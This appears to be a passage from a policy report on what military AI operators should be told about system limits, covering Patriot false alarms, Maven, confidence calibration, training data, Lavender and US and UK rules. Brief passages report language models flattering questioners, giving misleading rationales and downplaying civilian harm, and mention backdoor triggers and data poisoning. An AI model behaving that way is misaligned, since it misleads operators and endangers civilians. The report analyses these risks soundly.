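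The positive predictive value also depends on what is in the sky. If 1,000 missiles had come instead of 9, 96% of the alarms from the aid with 41 false alarms would have been correct, with no change to the software. A supplier can state the error rates once, but a military unit has to combine them with its own estimate of the traffic and recalculate the value when the traffic changes. The Defense Science Board's task force found a mismatch of this sort in 2003, when a system set up for heavy missile attacks was used among many friendly aircraft.

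Crews could not have learned the 18% figure from experience, because fifty alarms in a month among the roughly 60 Patriot units in Iraq is less than one per unit. Counting one track per sortie also simplifies what happened. The task force estimated that there were potentially millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could cause deaths. However, repeated observations of the same aircraft are not independent, so multiplying an error rate by millions would overstate the number of false alarms.

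A crew that knows only 18% of alarms are true has reason to look for a second sign before firing, if there is time, and its commander has reason to arrange for one. Ignoring the alarms would still let nine missiles through. Operators therefore need the miss rate and the false-alarm rate together.

Commanders can also write rules to guard against a known error. Brookings reports that by about 2020, the US Army's manual allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Crews could still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. But the system had labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so a rule that depends on the system's label would not have protected it. Whoever writes such a rule needs to know which kinds of object the system confuses with each other.

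Some labelling errors are harmless because they are too absurd to believe. In Somalia in 2017, Maven's early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings, errors that an analyst glancing at a blurred image could more easily believe.

An operator also has to know what a correct label leaves out. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers driving home, a claim the US military rejected. A statement of limits should make clear that the label "vehicle" does not show who is inside or whether they are enemies.

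### Outside the envelope

A system can fail visibly or silently. If a camera feed goes black, the operator stops using it. But a recogniser with a fixed list of vehicle types may give a vehicle of another type a name from that list.

Shaya tested a version of this problem that a military could easily create by updating its image library piecemeal. When the closest images of every vehicle type were 45 degrees from the test angle, the network's accuracy was 22.4%. Shaya then added images from the test angle for most types but left out a few. Accuracy on the omitted types fell to 9.0%, because the network misidentified most of them as types that had been added. An update that improves a system overall can therefore make it worse on whatever the update omits. Operators need to know which types are missing and whether the system can label a vehicle "unknown".

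Commanders should be told which signs indicate that a system is outside the conditions it can handle, such as the first snowfall or the arrival of a new enemy vehicle. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set criteria for continued use and be ready to withdraw a system when conditions change. The sign may be as small as a drop of ocean spray, which Manson reports can interfere with tracking on drone boats that have a single camera.

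Enemies deliberately try to push a system outside the conditions in which it works reliably. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested a detector of military vehicles on photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting and multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The photographs were mostly close-ups, and the vehicles generally remained visible. The difficulty was telling vehicle types apart, because the camouflage hid the distinguishing details. An operator could therefore trust such a detector to find a vehicle but still need another source to identify its type.

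Retraining can reduce this limit more for some kinds of camouflage than for others. Stein and colleagues used image generators to add camouflage to the training images. This raised a standard detection score, measured out of 100, by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. The gain for multi-spectral camouflage was 4.4 points, even after they had tuned the generator on real examples. Operators told only that the detector "handles camouflage" would not learn of this difference.

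The IAPS memo lists less visible attacks, such as feeding a system false sensor readings, corrupting its training data, or planting a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only under certain conditions. Operators can guard against false readings by comparing sensors, but they can do little about a hidden trigger, so testers and security staff should handle that risk. Any list of weaknesses would also help the enemy, but operators can often follow an instruction such as "confirm vehicles under netting with a second sensor" without knowing the details of the attack.

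### What a confidence score means

Many systems attach a score to each call, and an operator facing hundreds of boxes can use it to decide where to look first. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts how one officer described agreeing with Maven's algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Such an officer could use a score to decide when to stop and look, if the score means what it appears to mean.

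Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. Of all the calls that a calibrated system scores at 80%, 80% are correct. Testers commonly measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort calls into groups with similar scores, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

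ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |a − c|

Here n is the number of calls in a group, N is the number of calls in total, a is the group's accuracy and c is its average confidence. Zero is perfect. Suppose a detector makes 100 calls:

| Average confidence (c) | Calls (n) | Correct | Accuracy (a) | Gap | Gap × n ÷ N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points | 1.5 |
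| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The ECE is 10 percentage points, or 0.10. The table is more useful to an operator because it shows that the gap is largest among the calls that look safest to accept.

The total can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose that 40 of the 50 most confident calls were over desert, where 38 were right, and 10 were over snow, where 2 were right. The 95% score would then match the detector's accuracy over desert, but its accuracy over snow would be only 20%. A low ECE is not enough either. A detector that gave every call the same score, equal to its average accuracy, would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help operators choose which calls to check. Operators need calibration figures for each condition and evidence that right calls tend to score higher than wrong ones.

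Confidence scores can also be miscalibrated when targets are rarer in use than in testing. On a test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft, the imaginary aid that misreads one friendly track in 1,000 would be right in 99.9% of its alarms. If the same aid displayed that figure over Iraq, where 18% of its alarms were true, the score would be far too high. A statement should therefore give the mix of targets the testers used.

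For systems that forecast events, Probasco and colleagues prefer a statement that unrest followed in 90% of the cases where certain indicators appeared to one that "there is a 90% chance of an uprising." They prefer it because it describes past cases and leaves the prediction to the reader. The statement would be more useful if it also gave the number of cases, since 9 out of 10 is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000, and uprisings are rare, so the number may be small.

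### What changed in the current version

Operators learn how a system behaves by using it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Defense One (2017) reported that in Maven's first trials, accuracy at identifying objects rose from about 60% to about 80% in just over a week, after a handful of software updates. An analyst who had learned to distrust the early version would have been too sceptical a fortnight later. Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that early in the Ukraine war, the military asked suppliers to retrain algorithms overnight.

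An update notice should list what got worse as well as what improved, because average performance can rise while performance in one condition falls. It should also list the old workarounds crews should drop. A system can become less reliable without an update, when the enemy or the season changes, so the notice should include the date of the last test as well as the version number.

### Why language-model assistants need a different statement

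Testers can define the limits of a vehicle detector because it takes one kind of input and chooses from a fixed list of labels. This is harder for a language-model assistant, which accepts any question. Probasco and colleagues criticise early products that resembled an all-purpose "battle buddy", for tasks ranging from identifying enemy units and analysing intelligence to sending commands to uncrewed vehicles. They expect operators to use such tools for untested tasks unless someone specifies which tasks have been tested.

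The statement should therefore begin with tasks. It might say that testers have checked the assistant's summaries of English-language reports of up to 20 pages, but have not tested its judgment of what a ship is carrying. An analyst could then decide whether to use the assistant for the job at hand. The assistant's limits are less definite than a detector's, because two requests for a summary can differ in ways no tester foresaw.

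Invented content requires a different measure of error. For a summary, the useful figures are the share of claims that the source does not support and the share of important facts left out. Suppose 98% of an assistant's claims are supported by the source and errors occur independently. A summary with 20 claims would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, which a reader told only that the assistant is "98% accurate" would probably not guess.

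Asking the assistant to explain its answer is a poor way to check it. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models produced rationales that fitted users' expectations but did not reflect how the models had reached their answers. Other research they cite found that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Operators should be told that a persuasive explanation is not evidence and that they need to open the source document. They also cannot know how much weight to give "I am 90% sure" in a chatbot's reply unless testers have compared such phrases with how often the answers were right.

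The wording of a question can change the answer. Manson notes that these models tend to agree with the questioner, and that several studies have found they tend to recommend escalation. The IAPS memo warns that an assistant could play down expected civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. It says such failures have appeared in experiments and could plausibly affect military use, but this is weaker evidence than failures observed in operations.

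Testers could measure the effect by asking the same question ten different ways and reporting how often the conclusion changes. If a model answers yes both to "Is this convoy military?" and to "Is this convoy civilian?", its agreement is not evidence for either. An operator who knew about this tendency could ask neutral questions and also put the opposite case to the model. Manson mentions another safeguard, having the model check its answer before showing it, but it is unclear to what extent the US military does this. The model may also repeat its mistake when it checks.

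These assistants also leave less time for checking. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards, and that Manson is concerned that the ability to cross-check is eroding. With the same number of reviewers, each target would get a fifth of the attention. A long list of general cautions would be little use at that pace, so the statement has to identify the few claims that most need checking.

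One product may need both kinds of statement. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which uses computer vision to detect objects and lets people ask about the results in plain English. If 80% of the detections were right and the language model reported 95% of them faithfully, about 76% of the model's sentences would correctly describe something that was there. An operator reading such a sentence needs to be able to check the original image, and to know which limits apply to the detector and which to the language model.

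## What should operators be told about the data a system learned from?

Any list of tested limits has gaps. The training data gives operators clues to what is missing, because a model usually does worst on things it has seen few examples of. Holland Michel (2021) warns in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that autonomous systems may not perform in the field as they did in testing. Part of the reason is that data is hard to collect in conflict zones. Labelled data is also scarce. Developers can find thousands or even millions of labelled pictures of birds and stop signs, as Whitty (2022) points out in *The Battle with Data*, but someone has to gather and label images from military sensors specially.

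Most operators who learn that 3% of the training images show winter scenes can't work out what this means for the detections on their screens. So someone has to turn each fact about the data into a statement about how to use the system. The table does this for an imaginary vehicle detector.

| Property | Fact about the data | What an operator could be told |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Most images come from parades and arms fairs | Expect more misses on dirty, damaged or half-hidden vehicles |
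| Age | The newest image dates from March 2024 | It has never seen vehicles that entered service later |
| Places and conditions | Few winter images, and none in the test set | Untested in snow |
| Numbers per category | 40,000 lorries but 60 launchers | Don't rely on it to find launchers |
| Labellers and definition | Contractors marked anything carrying a long tube as a launcher | "Launcher" can mean a crane lorry |
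| Label error | A recheck found a tenth of the test labels wrong | Use the corrected accuracy figure, not the original |
| Synthetic share | A computer generated all the night images | Untested on real night images |
| Overlap with the test set | Training and test images come from the same videos | Expect lower accuracy in new places |

### From a gap in the data to a limit in use

A shortage of winter images in the training set is a reason to suspect that a detector is weak in snow, but whether it was tested in snow needs a separate check. Developers often split one collection of images into a training set and a test set, so the test set usually lacks winter images too, and then nobody has measured how the detector performs in snow. But the detector might have passed a thorough snow trial, and calling it "untested in snow" would then be false. Operators should be told the trial result instead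 of the shortage of training images, because the result is a better guide to the detector's performance.

The age of the data matters because conditions change after training ends. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in 2025 after a workshop with 15 experts, calls this data drift. In one of its examples, the share of people with disabilities rises from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. A system that counts civilians near a target could miss more people as the war goes on if its training data included no wheelchair users. A commander needs to know that the count may leave out wheelchair users, and that a count of zero does not mean no civilians are present. Collecting more data on local people to close this gap usually means more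 surveillance of them.

Some events are rare in training data because they rarely happen. Participants in the SIPRI workshop discussed an imaginary loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area before striking, whose designers had trained it to hold back when it detected arms raised above a head. They objected that people surrender in different ways in different cultures, and SIPRI adds that datasets often have too few examples of surrender. If a commander is told that the weapon recognises surrender only as two raised arms, the commander can decide not to use it against people.

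Developers often fill gaps like these with synthetic data, which is artificial data whose properties usually derive from an original set. UNIDIR (2024) says it appeals to developers because real data can be expensive to collect, lacking in some fields or restricted by law, but cautions that synthetic data is "no panacea" and can worsen the problems it is meant to solve. Generated images of a camouflaged vehicle can only be as accurate as the generator's model of that camouflage. In the experiment by Stein and colleagues, synthetic images helped much more with foliage than with multi-spectral camouflage. Whether a system was tested on real images probably matters more to an operator than how much of its training data was synthetic. A detector trained mostly on generated images that then did well on 2,000 real ones deserves more trust than one both trained and tested on generated images.

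Overlap between training and test data inflates a system's test score. Two frames taken a second apart are nearly the same picture, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can score well by memorizing. Suppose 60% of the test images are near-copies of training images, and the detector gets 99% of those right but only 70% of the others. Its reported accuracy would be about 87%, but a unit using it in a new place should expect about 70%. The gap can be far larger, as it was for the radar network that Shaya tested in new places.

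### How many test images are enough?

Suppose one detector gets 18 out of 20 snow images right and another gets 1,800 out of 2,000. Both score 90%, but the evidence for the second score is much stronger. Testers express this difference with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy.

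The simplest formula works badly here, because with 20 images it gives an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct, n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Test result | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | (0.996 ± 0.163) ÷ 1.192 | 70% to 97% |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | (0.901 ± 0.013) ÷ 1.002 | 89% to 91% |

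The first detector's error rate over snow might be anywhere from 3% to 30%. A commander who needs at least 85% accuracy there can use the second detector but can't yet count on the first. Few operators will want to see the interval. A label such as "Lightly tested in snow: 18 of 20 correct" gives them the essential point, and the commander can ask for a larger trial.

The calculation assumes that every image is an independent test, which is often untrue of video. At 25 frames a second, 2,000 frames are 80 seconds of film and may show a single lorry. The interval would still be 89% to 91%, but it would mean very little. Testers should therefore count separate vehicles, places and days as well as images.

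### When the labels are wrong

To score a detector, testers compare its answers with labels that people have usually supplied, and people make mistakes. Take a yes-or-no task such as "launcher or not". Let a be the system's true accuracy and e the share of test labels that are wrong, and assume the wrong labels fall at random. Testers mark an answer correct when it matches the label. It matches if the system and the label are both right, or if both are wrong, since with only two possible answers two wrong ones agree:

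Measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a tenth of the labels used to score it are wrong, a system that is right 95% of the time will score 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86). A perfect system would score only 90%.

If experts recheck a sample of labels and so estimate e, testers can work backwards:

a = (measured accuracy − e) ÷ (1 − 2e) = (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.95

Operators should get the accuracy figure corrected for labeling errors. An analyst who sees the uncorrected 86% may reject advice worth following, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Telling the analyst that a tenth of the labels were wrong leaves the calculation to the person with the least time to do it.

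Random label errors do more damage when the target is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images show a launcher. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, 90 launchers keep the right label and 990 other images are wrongly labeled "launcher". About 92% of the images labeled "launcher" would then contain none, so a score on that test would not show how well the system finds launchers.

Systematic labelling errors can make a system look better than it is. Suppose the labellers always mark crane lorries as launchers, in both the training set and the test set, and crane lorries appear in 10% of the images. A model that copies the labellers perfectly will score 100% on the test but be right about only 90% of the images. Adding more test images labelled the same way would not expose the problem. To find it, someone has to read the labellers' definition of a launcher or recheck their work.

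### Lavender and the definition of a militant

When a system classifies people, the definition is harder to settle and mistakes are deadlier. In +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war described software, called Lavender, that gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same traits in everyone else. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phone numbers could raise a score, according to *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished.

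Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers give the model examples of suspected militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. Because the training data includes no confirmed civilians, developers cannot use it to measure how often the model mistakes a civilian for a militant. The results depend heavily on whom the developers chose as examples.

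A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. The source thought this made the system more likely to pick out civilians who communicate in similar ways. The army also changed the definition while using the system. A senior officer said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Under broader definitions, the system flagged police officers and civil defence staff.

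The reported error rate of about 10% came from a check two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. According to +972's sources, the army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without reviewing the evidence behind each name. The sample was large enough to estimate the error rate to within a few percentage points. If it contained 300 people, the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 14%.

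It is less clear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 describes the 90% in one place as accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and in another takes the remaining 10% to be people outside Hamas's military wing. A clerk on the Hamas government's payroll could count as affiliated without belonging to the military wing, so the share of flagged people who were not fighters might have been well above 10%. The figure is also a positive predictive value, meaning that it covers only people the system had flagged, and it applies to the threshold in force at the time. The same senior officer said that when targets ran short, the army attacked at a lower threshold, which would normally produce more mistakes.

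An analyst told only that the system was "90% accurate" would have learned none of this. It would have been more useful to say, "Nine in ten people the system flagged at this threshold had some tie to Hamas. They may include police and civil defence workers, so check what the person does."

The army rejects the whole account. *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024) denies that the army uses AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. A longer IDF reply (2024, updated October 2026) adds that a person's presence in the database can never be the only basis for an attack. It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently and an authorised officer must approve the result. Neither reply gives an error rate or explains who counted as a militant.

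The denial that the army predicts who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. The officer described a tool that scored people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The officer did not name Lavender, but three people familiar with the army's systems later told Dwoskin that Lavender scores people in this way.

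Later reporting disputes early accounts of how quickly analysts checked the names. One officer told +972 that checks on suspected junior militants took about 20 seconds and confirmed only that the target was a man. Dwoskin reports that vetting recommendations from Lavender and a related system took between three minutes and five hours. On that evidence, Kahn and colleagues judge that the first reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.

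That conclusion goes further than the investigation it cites. Two of Dwoskin's sources said the army cut the required number of human-derived sources from two to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, and another person said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male. These accounts may well describe different units in different weeks, and none of them settles the error rate or the definition. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions.

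### Raw facts or their consequences

The experts SIPRI consulted favour giving operators raw facts about what the training data represented, how people labelled it, how developers trained the system and how it performed in tests. An operator with this information could notice if the data does not match the place where the unit is fighting. After an accident, investigators could use the same facts to work out what went wrong.

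Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* gives another reason: models absorb assumptions nobody wrote down. If a system learned that people digging beside a road at night are planting bombs, it will raise false alarms in countries where road crews work at night to avoid the heat. A local officer might immediately spot this problem, which a supplier on another continent might never consider. The article also raises the question of how many children holding sticks were in the training data of a system for detecting people with guns. An operator who knew there were none would have reason to look again at a small figure holding a long object.

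Whitty, however, suggests that a person supervising a system that sorts friend from foe would want to know that the model is current and rigorously tested. That is a conclusion about the data, which an operator can read in a second. SIPRI itself leaves open whether asking users to spot bias would overburden them in a fast operation. Raw facts can also mislead. "Trained on 4 million images" sounds reassuring, but an operator can't tell from it whether any of the images show snow. Nobody can reliably predict performance from the number of images, because a model may learn more from 500 varied pictures than from 50,000 frames of the same road.

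The two views differ mainly over who should do the translating and how far to trust them. Testers have time and the full data, and they can run trials to check their suspicions. But they can misjudge how crews use a system, as the specialists did before Dhahran, and a supplier has an incentive to play down gaps. An operator sees the actual conditions but may have only seconds to think about them.

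Operators should probably be told how the training data affects what the system does, with a short reason whenever it would help them handle a case nobody listed. For example, "may misname new vehicles" is vague, while "was trained on no vehicle that entered service after March 2024" lets an operator work out which vehicles to doubt. Label counts, error rates and the share of synthetic data can go to testers and investigators, who can use them.

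Operators and legal advisers should see the full definitions of the labels used in the data, not just a summary. The people who label data can judge whether a crane lorry resembles a launcher, which is a technical matter, but they have no authority to decide whether a civil defence worker is a lawful target, which is a legal one. If a summary says only "militant", readers can't tell whether the labellers counted such workers as militants.

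Either kind of statement has to accompany the system's output up the chain of command. Dwoskin's sources said that Israeli analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. Those commanders could not have used a warning about Lavender's training data, because they did not know which findings it applied to.

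Researchers have tested how people respond to facts about training data, and the results are relevant to how much detail operators should get. Many militaries could not currently provide much detail, because suppliers often treat their data as a trade secret. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, though it is unclear how many states take that position.

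### What facts about training data cannot reveal

Even a full description of the training data would not show what the model learned from it. A list of the images would not have revealed that Shaya's network had learned the places as well as the vehicles. SIPRI reports that some technical experts think nobody can sufficiently audit systems that rely on machine learning. The problem is worse for products built on general-purpose models, whose private developers did not train them for any particular battlefield.

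Some failures will also surprise everyone, so a list of data gaps shouldn't be treated as complete, though an operator who reads one may assume it is. In a UNIDIR press release, Holland Michel calls the ways autonomous systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That is a fair warning but too strong as a general rule, since anyone who had seen a desert training set could have predicted trouble in snow.

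The training data also doesn't show the threshold at which commanders choose to act. Two units using the same model could set different thresholds, so one could attack people whom the other would leave alone.

A warning about training data cannot reveal errors in input data, such as the old database entry reported in the Minab strike. +972's sources said Lavender mistook some people for militants because they communicated much as militants do, and such a warning could have covered those mistakes. The sources said it mistook others because they shared a militant's name or were using a phone that a militant once owned. Those mistakes came from the records and signals the system was reading at the time, so an analyst would have to check who had the phone that day.

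Human Rights Watch found another example in data the Israeli army had published online, apparently by mistake. The data seemed to come from tools for tracking evacuation and estimating civilian harm, and its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used the file. Separately, a soldier told Dwoskin that a unit estimated how many people remained in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby tower. The estimate left out children without phones and anyone whose phone battery had died.

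## What do military rules already require operators to be told?

Most military rules on this subject require training in a system's limits but let each armed service decide what the training covers. American rules also require testers to record facts about a system's data and performance, but these records are mainly for officials who buy weapons.

Four American documents matter most, three of them from the Department of Defense. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs weapons with autonomous functions. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers the testing of new systems in realistic conditions, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders new training and a rewrite of DoDD 3000.09.

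Elsewhere, the main texts are JSP 936, a directive on AI from Britain's Ministry of Defence; NATO's principles of responsible use; the Political Declaration; and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems but offers a civilian comparison.

| Instrument | Duty | Who owes it to whom | Does it bind? | Status in early December 2026 |
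|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Train people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations | Armed services, to operators and commanders | Yes, inside the Pentagon | In force since January 2023; rewrite due by 3 September 2026 |
| Instruction 5000.98 | Test systems realistically and report the results | Testers, to senior officials and Congress | Yes, inside the Pentagon | In force since December 2024 |
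| Manual 5000.101 | Document data and model limits; test how well users cope | Programme managers and testers, to "stakeholders" | Yes, inside the Pentagon | In force since December 2024; excludes generative AI |
| NSPM-11 | Teach AI's capabilities and limitations | Defence and intelligence chiefs, to "relevant personnel" | Yes, on the executive branch, but nobody can sue under it | Signed in June 2026; curriculum due by 3 October |
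| JSP 936 | Make sure the relevant people understand AI systems | British defence organisations, to those people | Yes, inside the ministry | In force since November 2024 |
| NATO principles | Make AI understandable and transparent | Allies, to one another | Politically only | Adopted in 2021 |
| Political Declaration | Train users and approvers to understand limits and resist automation bias | Endorsing states, to their personnel | No | Open to endorsement since 2023 |
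| Additional Protocol I | Do everything feasible to verify targets | People who plan or decide on attacks, to civilians | Yes, on states that joined | In force since 1978 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Give users written limits and the means to oversee the system | Suppliers, to organisations that use it | Yes, but not for military systems | Due in August 2026; delay proposed |

### Training under Directive 3000.09

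The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires the heads of the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. They must also establish and periodically review training so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it.

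Services must train operators on a weapon's limitations but don't have to certify that operators know them. A service could therefore certify someone who attended the course but can't name one condition in which the weapon fails. The training requirement also doesn't specify content such as miss rates, false alarms or changes in the latest version, so a service could meet it with a precise list of limits or an hour of general cautions.

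Defensive weapons that a person supervises, such as Patriot, can skip the directive's senior review, in which three top officials approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. These weapons are still subject to the training duties, and their controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. If Patriot's controls had met that standard in 2003, the tactical director might have seen that bringing the launchers to "ready" in automatic mode would make them fire.

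The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not protect an analyst who studies Maven's yellow boxes or asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo, even if the result leads to an attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. The House version of the annual defence bill would instead make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That wording would cover most of the decision-support systems that commanders now use.

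President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The definitions also affect disclosure, because they determine whose training the directive covers.

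The memorandum also orders a curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of the "current AI frontier". It is for personnel across defence and intelligence, who could include the analyst with the chatbot. But a course on what language models in general get wrong would not tell the analyst whether anyone had tested this assistant on cargo manifests.

Congress may put some of these duties into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text in June that would make the directive's review process law and require weapons to give their controllers adequate monitoring data. S. 4682, a bill introduced in Congress, would require enough information on a weapon's status and "decision logic" for operators to understand and oversee it. Neither had become law by early December 2026. Both would mostly provide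 information about what a weapon is doing at that moment, and an operator can monitor a detector closely without learning that it misses most lorries in snow.

### What testers must find out, and who receives it

The AI testing manual requires the Pentagon to collect much of what an operator might want to know. A programme must document how it prepared its datasets, along with their quality, suitable uses and limitations. Test plans must explain how the training data relates to the test data, including how well it covers the conditions the system will face, and must distinguish real data from synthetic data.

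Testers also keep an independent test set that developers never see. It must include unfamiliar examples, to show how well the system performs when conditions change, and it must not share any examples with the training data. The literal wording of this rule would still allow near-identical video frames in both sets, but a careful tester would exclude them.

Each test strategy must include a model card, a short document that states the model's intended use, measured performance and limits. It must also include a data card, which describes where a dataset came from, what it covers and how people labelled it. The required measures include precision, also called positive predictive value, and recall, the share of real targets that the system finds.

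The manual goes beyond most disclosure rules by requiring testers to examine the users as well as the machine. Testers must assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, "including when the system exits the expected performance envelope", and whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react to it. They also evaluate the instructions that users receive. Trials should therefore reveal any warning that crews read but do not understand before they have to rely on it in combat. But the manual sets no pass mark, so a programme could go ahead even if testers found that users understood little.

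Much less of this work is sure to reach a crew. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's test office, keeps a list of programmes for close oversight. Under the testing instruction, the director reports independently on these programmes to the defence secretary's office, the official who approves each stage of a purchase, the Joint Staff, the defence committees of Congress, the armed services and "other key stakeholders". The reports' stated purpose is to support acquisition decisions. The list of recipients does not name operators, so it gives a crew no right to the report. A service could still pass the findings to its training school, and its duty under the directive gives it good reason to.

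Users have representatives on the team that plans the tests. This should help testers learn how crews behave, which the specialists before Dhahran had misjudged.

The manual excludes generative AI, including chatbots, until testing procedures for it mature. Language-model assistants are among the most widely used AI tools in the US military, but they therefore fall outside both the directive's training duty and the manual's testing procedures. The presidential memorandum orders standardised test methods for national-security AI, which could fill part of the gap. But it only requires officials to submit them for White House review by early October, with publication "where appropriate".

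### Systems fielded in a hurry

Operators most need a statement of limits when they receive a system before testing is complete. In such cases, the testing instruction allows for an operational assessment, which judges an early version for one theatre and one use. An operator in Norway would need to know that a detector had passed an assessment only for the Gulf. Programmes bought through the urgent route are also exempt from follow-on testing, the later trials that check whether an update, a new environment or a new threat has changed performance.

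The US Army's test command writes capabilities and limitations reports, which are closer to what these operators need. They cover equipment that the Army sends to units before full testing is complete, and describe what testers have seen it do and where it falls short. The format would suit AI well because it is tied to the equipment being sent out and lets testers say that testing is unfinished. No such report on an AI system appears to be public, so outsiders can't judge whether the reports contain figures an operator could use.

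In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon test office that checks this work from 94 people to about 45 and ended its contractor support. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The testing rules stayed in place, and the services' own test agencies still run the trials, but about half as many people now review the plans and write the independent reports. The Senate committee's bill would add to their work by making the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as expected against an adapting enemy.

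Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test an assistant task by task. The strategy also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including testing requirements. The directive, the instruction and the manual are all Pentagon policy, so the board could in principle waive any duties in them that no statute also imposes. A duty that an official can waive to save time is least dependable in an urgent deployment, when the operator knows least about the system.

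### Britain, NATO and the talks in Geneva

JSP 936 applies to AI across British defence, including targeting software and chatbots as well as weapons. Each defence organisation has a senior officer responsible for applying it. The policy puts into practice five ethical principles that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and requires designers to build in ways for them to do so. The policy is broader than the American directive but looser, because one unit could interpret "appropriately" as a table of error rates and another as a short briefing.

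NATO's principle of explainability and traceability commits allies to AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent", without specifying who must understand what. NATO has worked on a certification standard for responsible AI, but the principles leave most of the detail to national forces.

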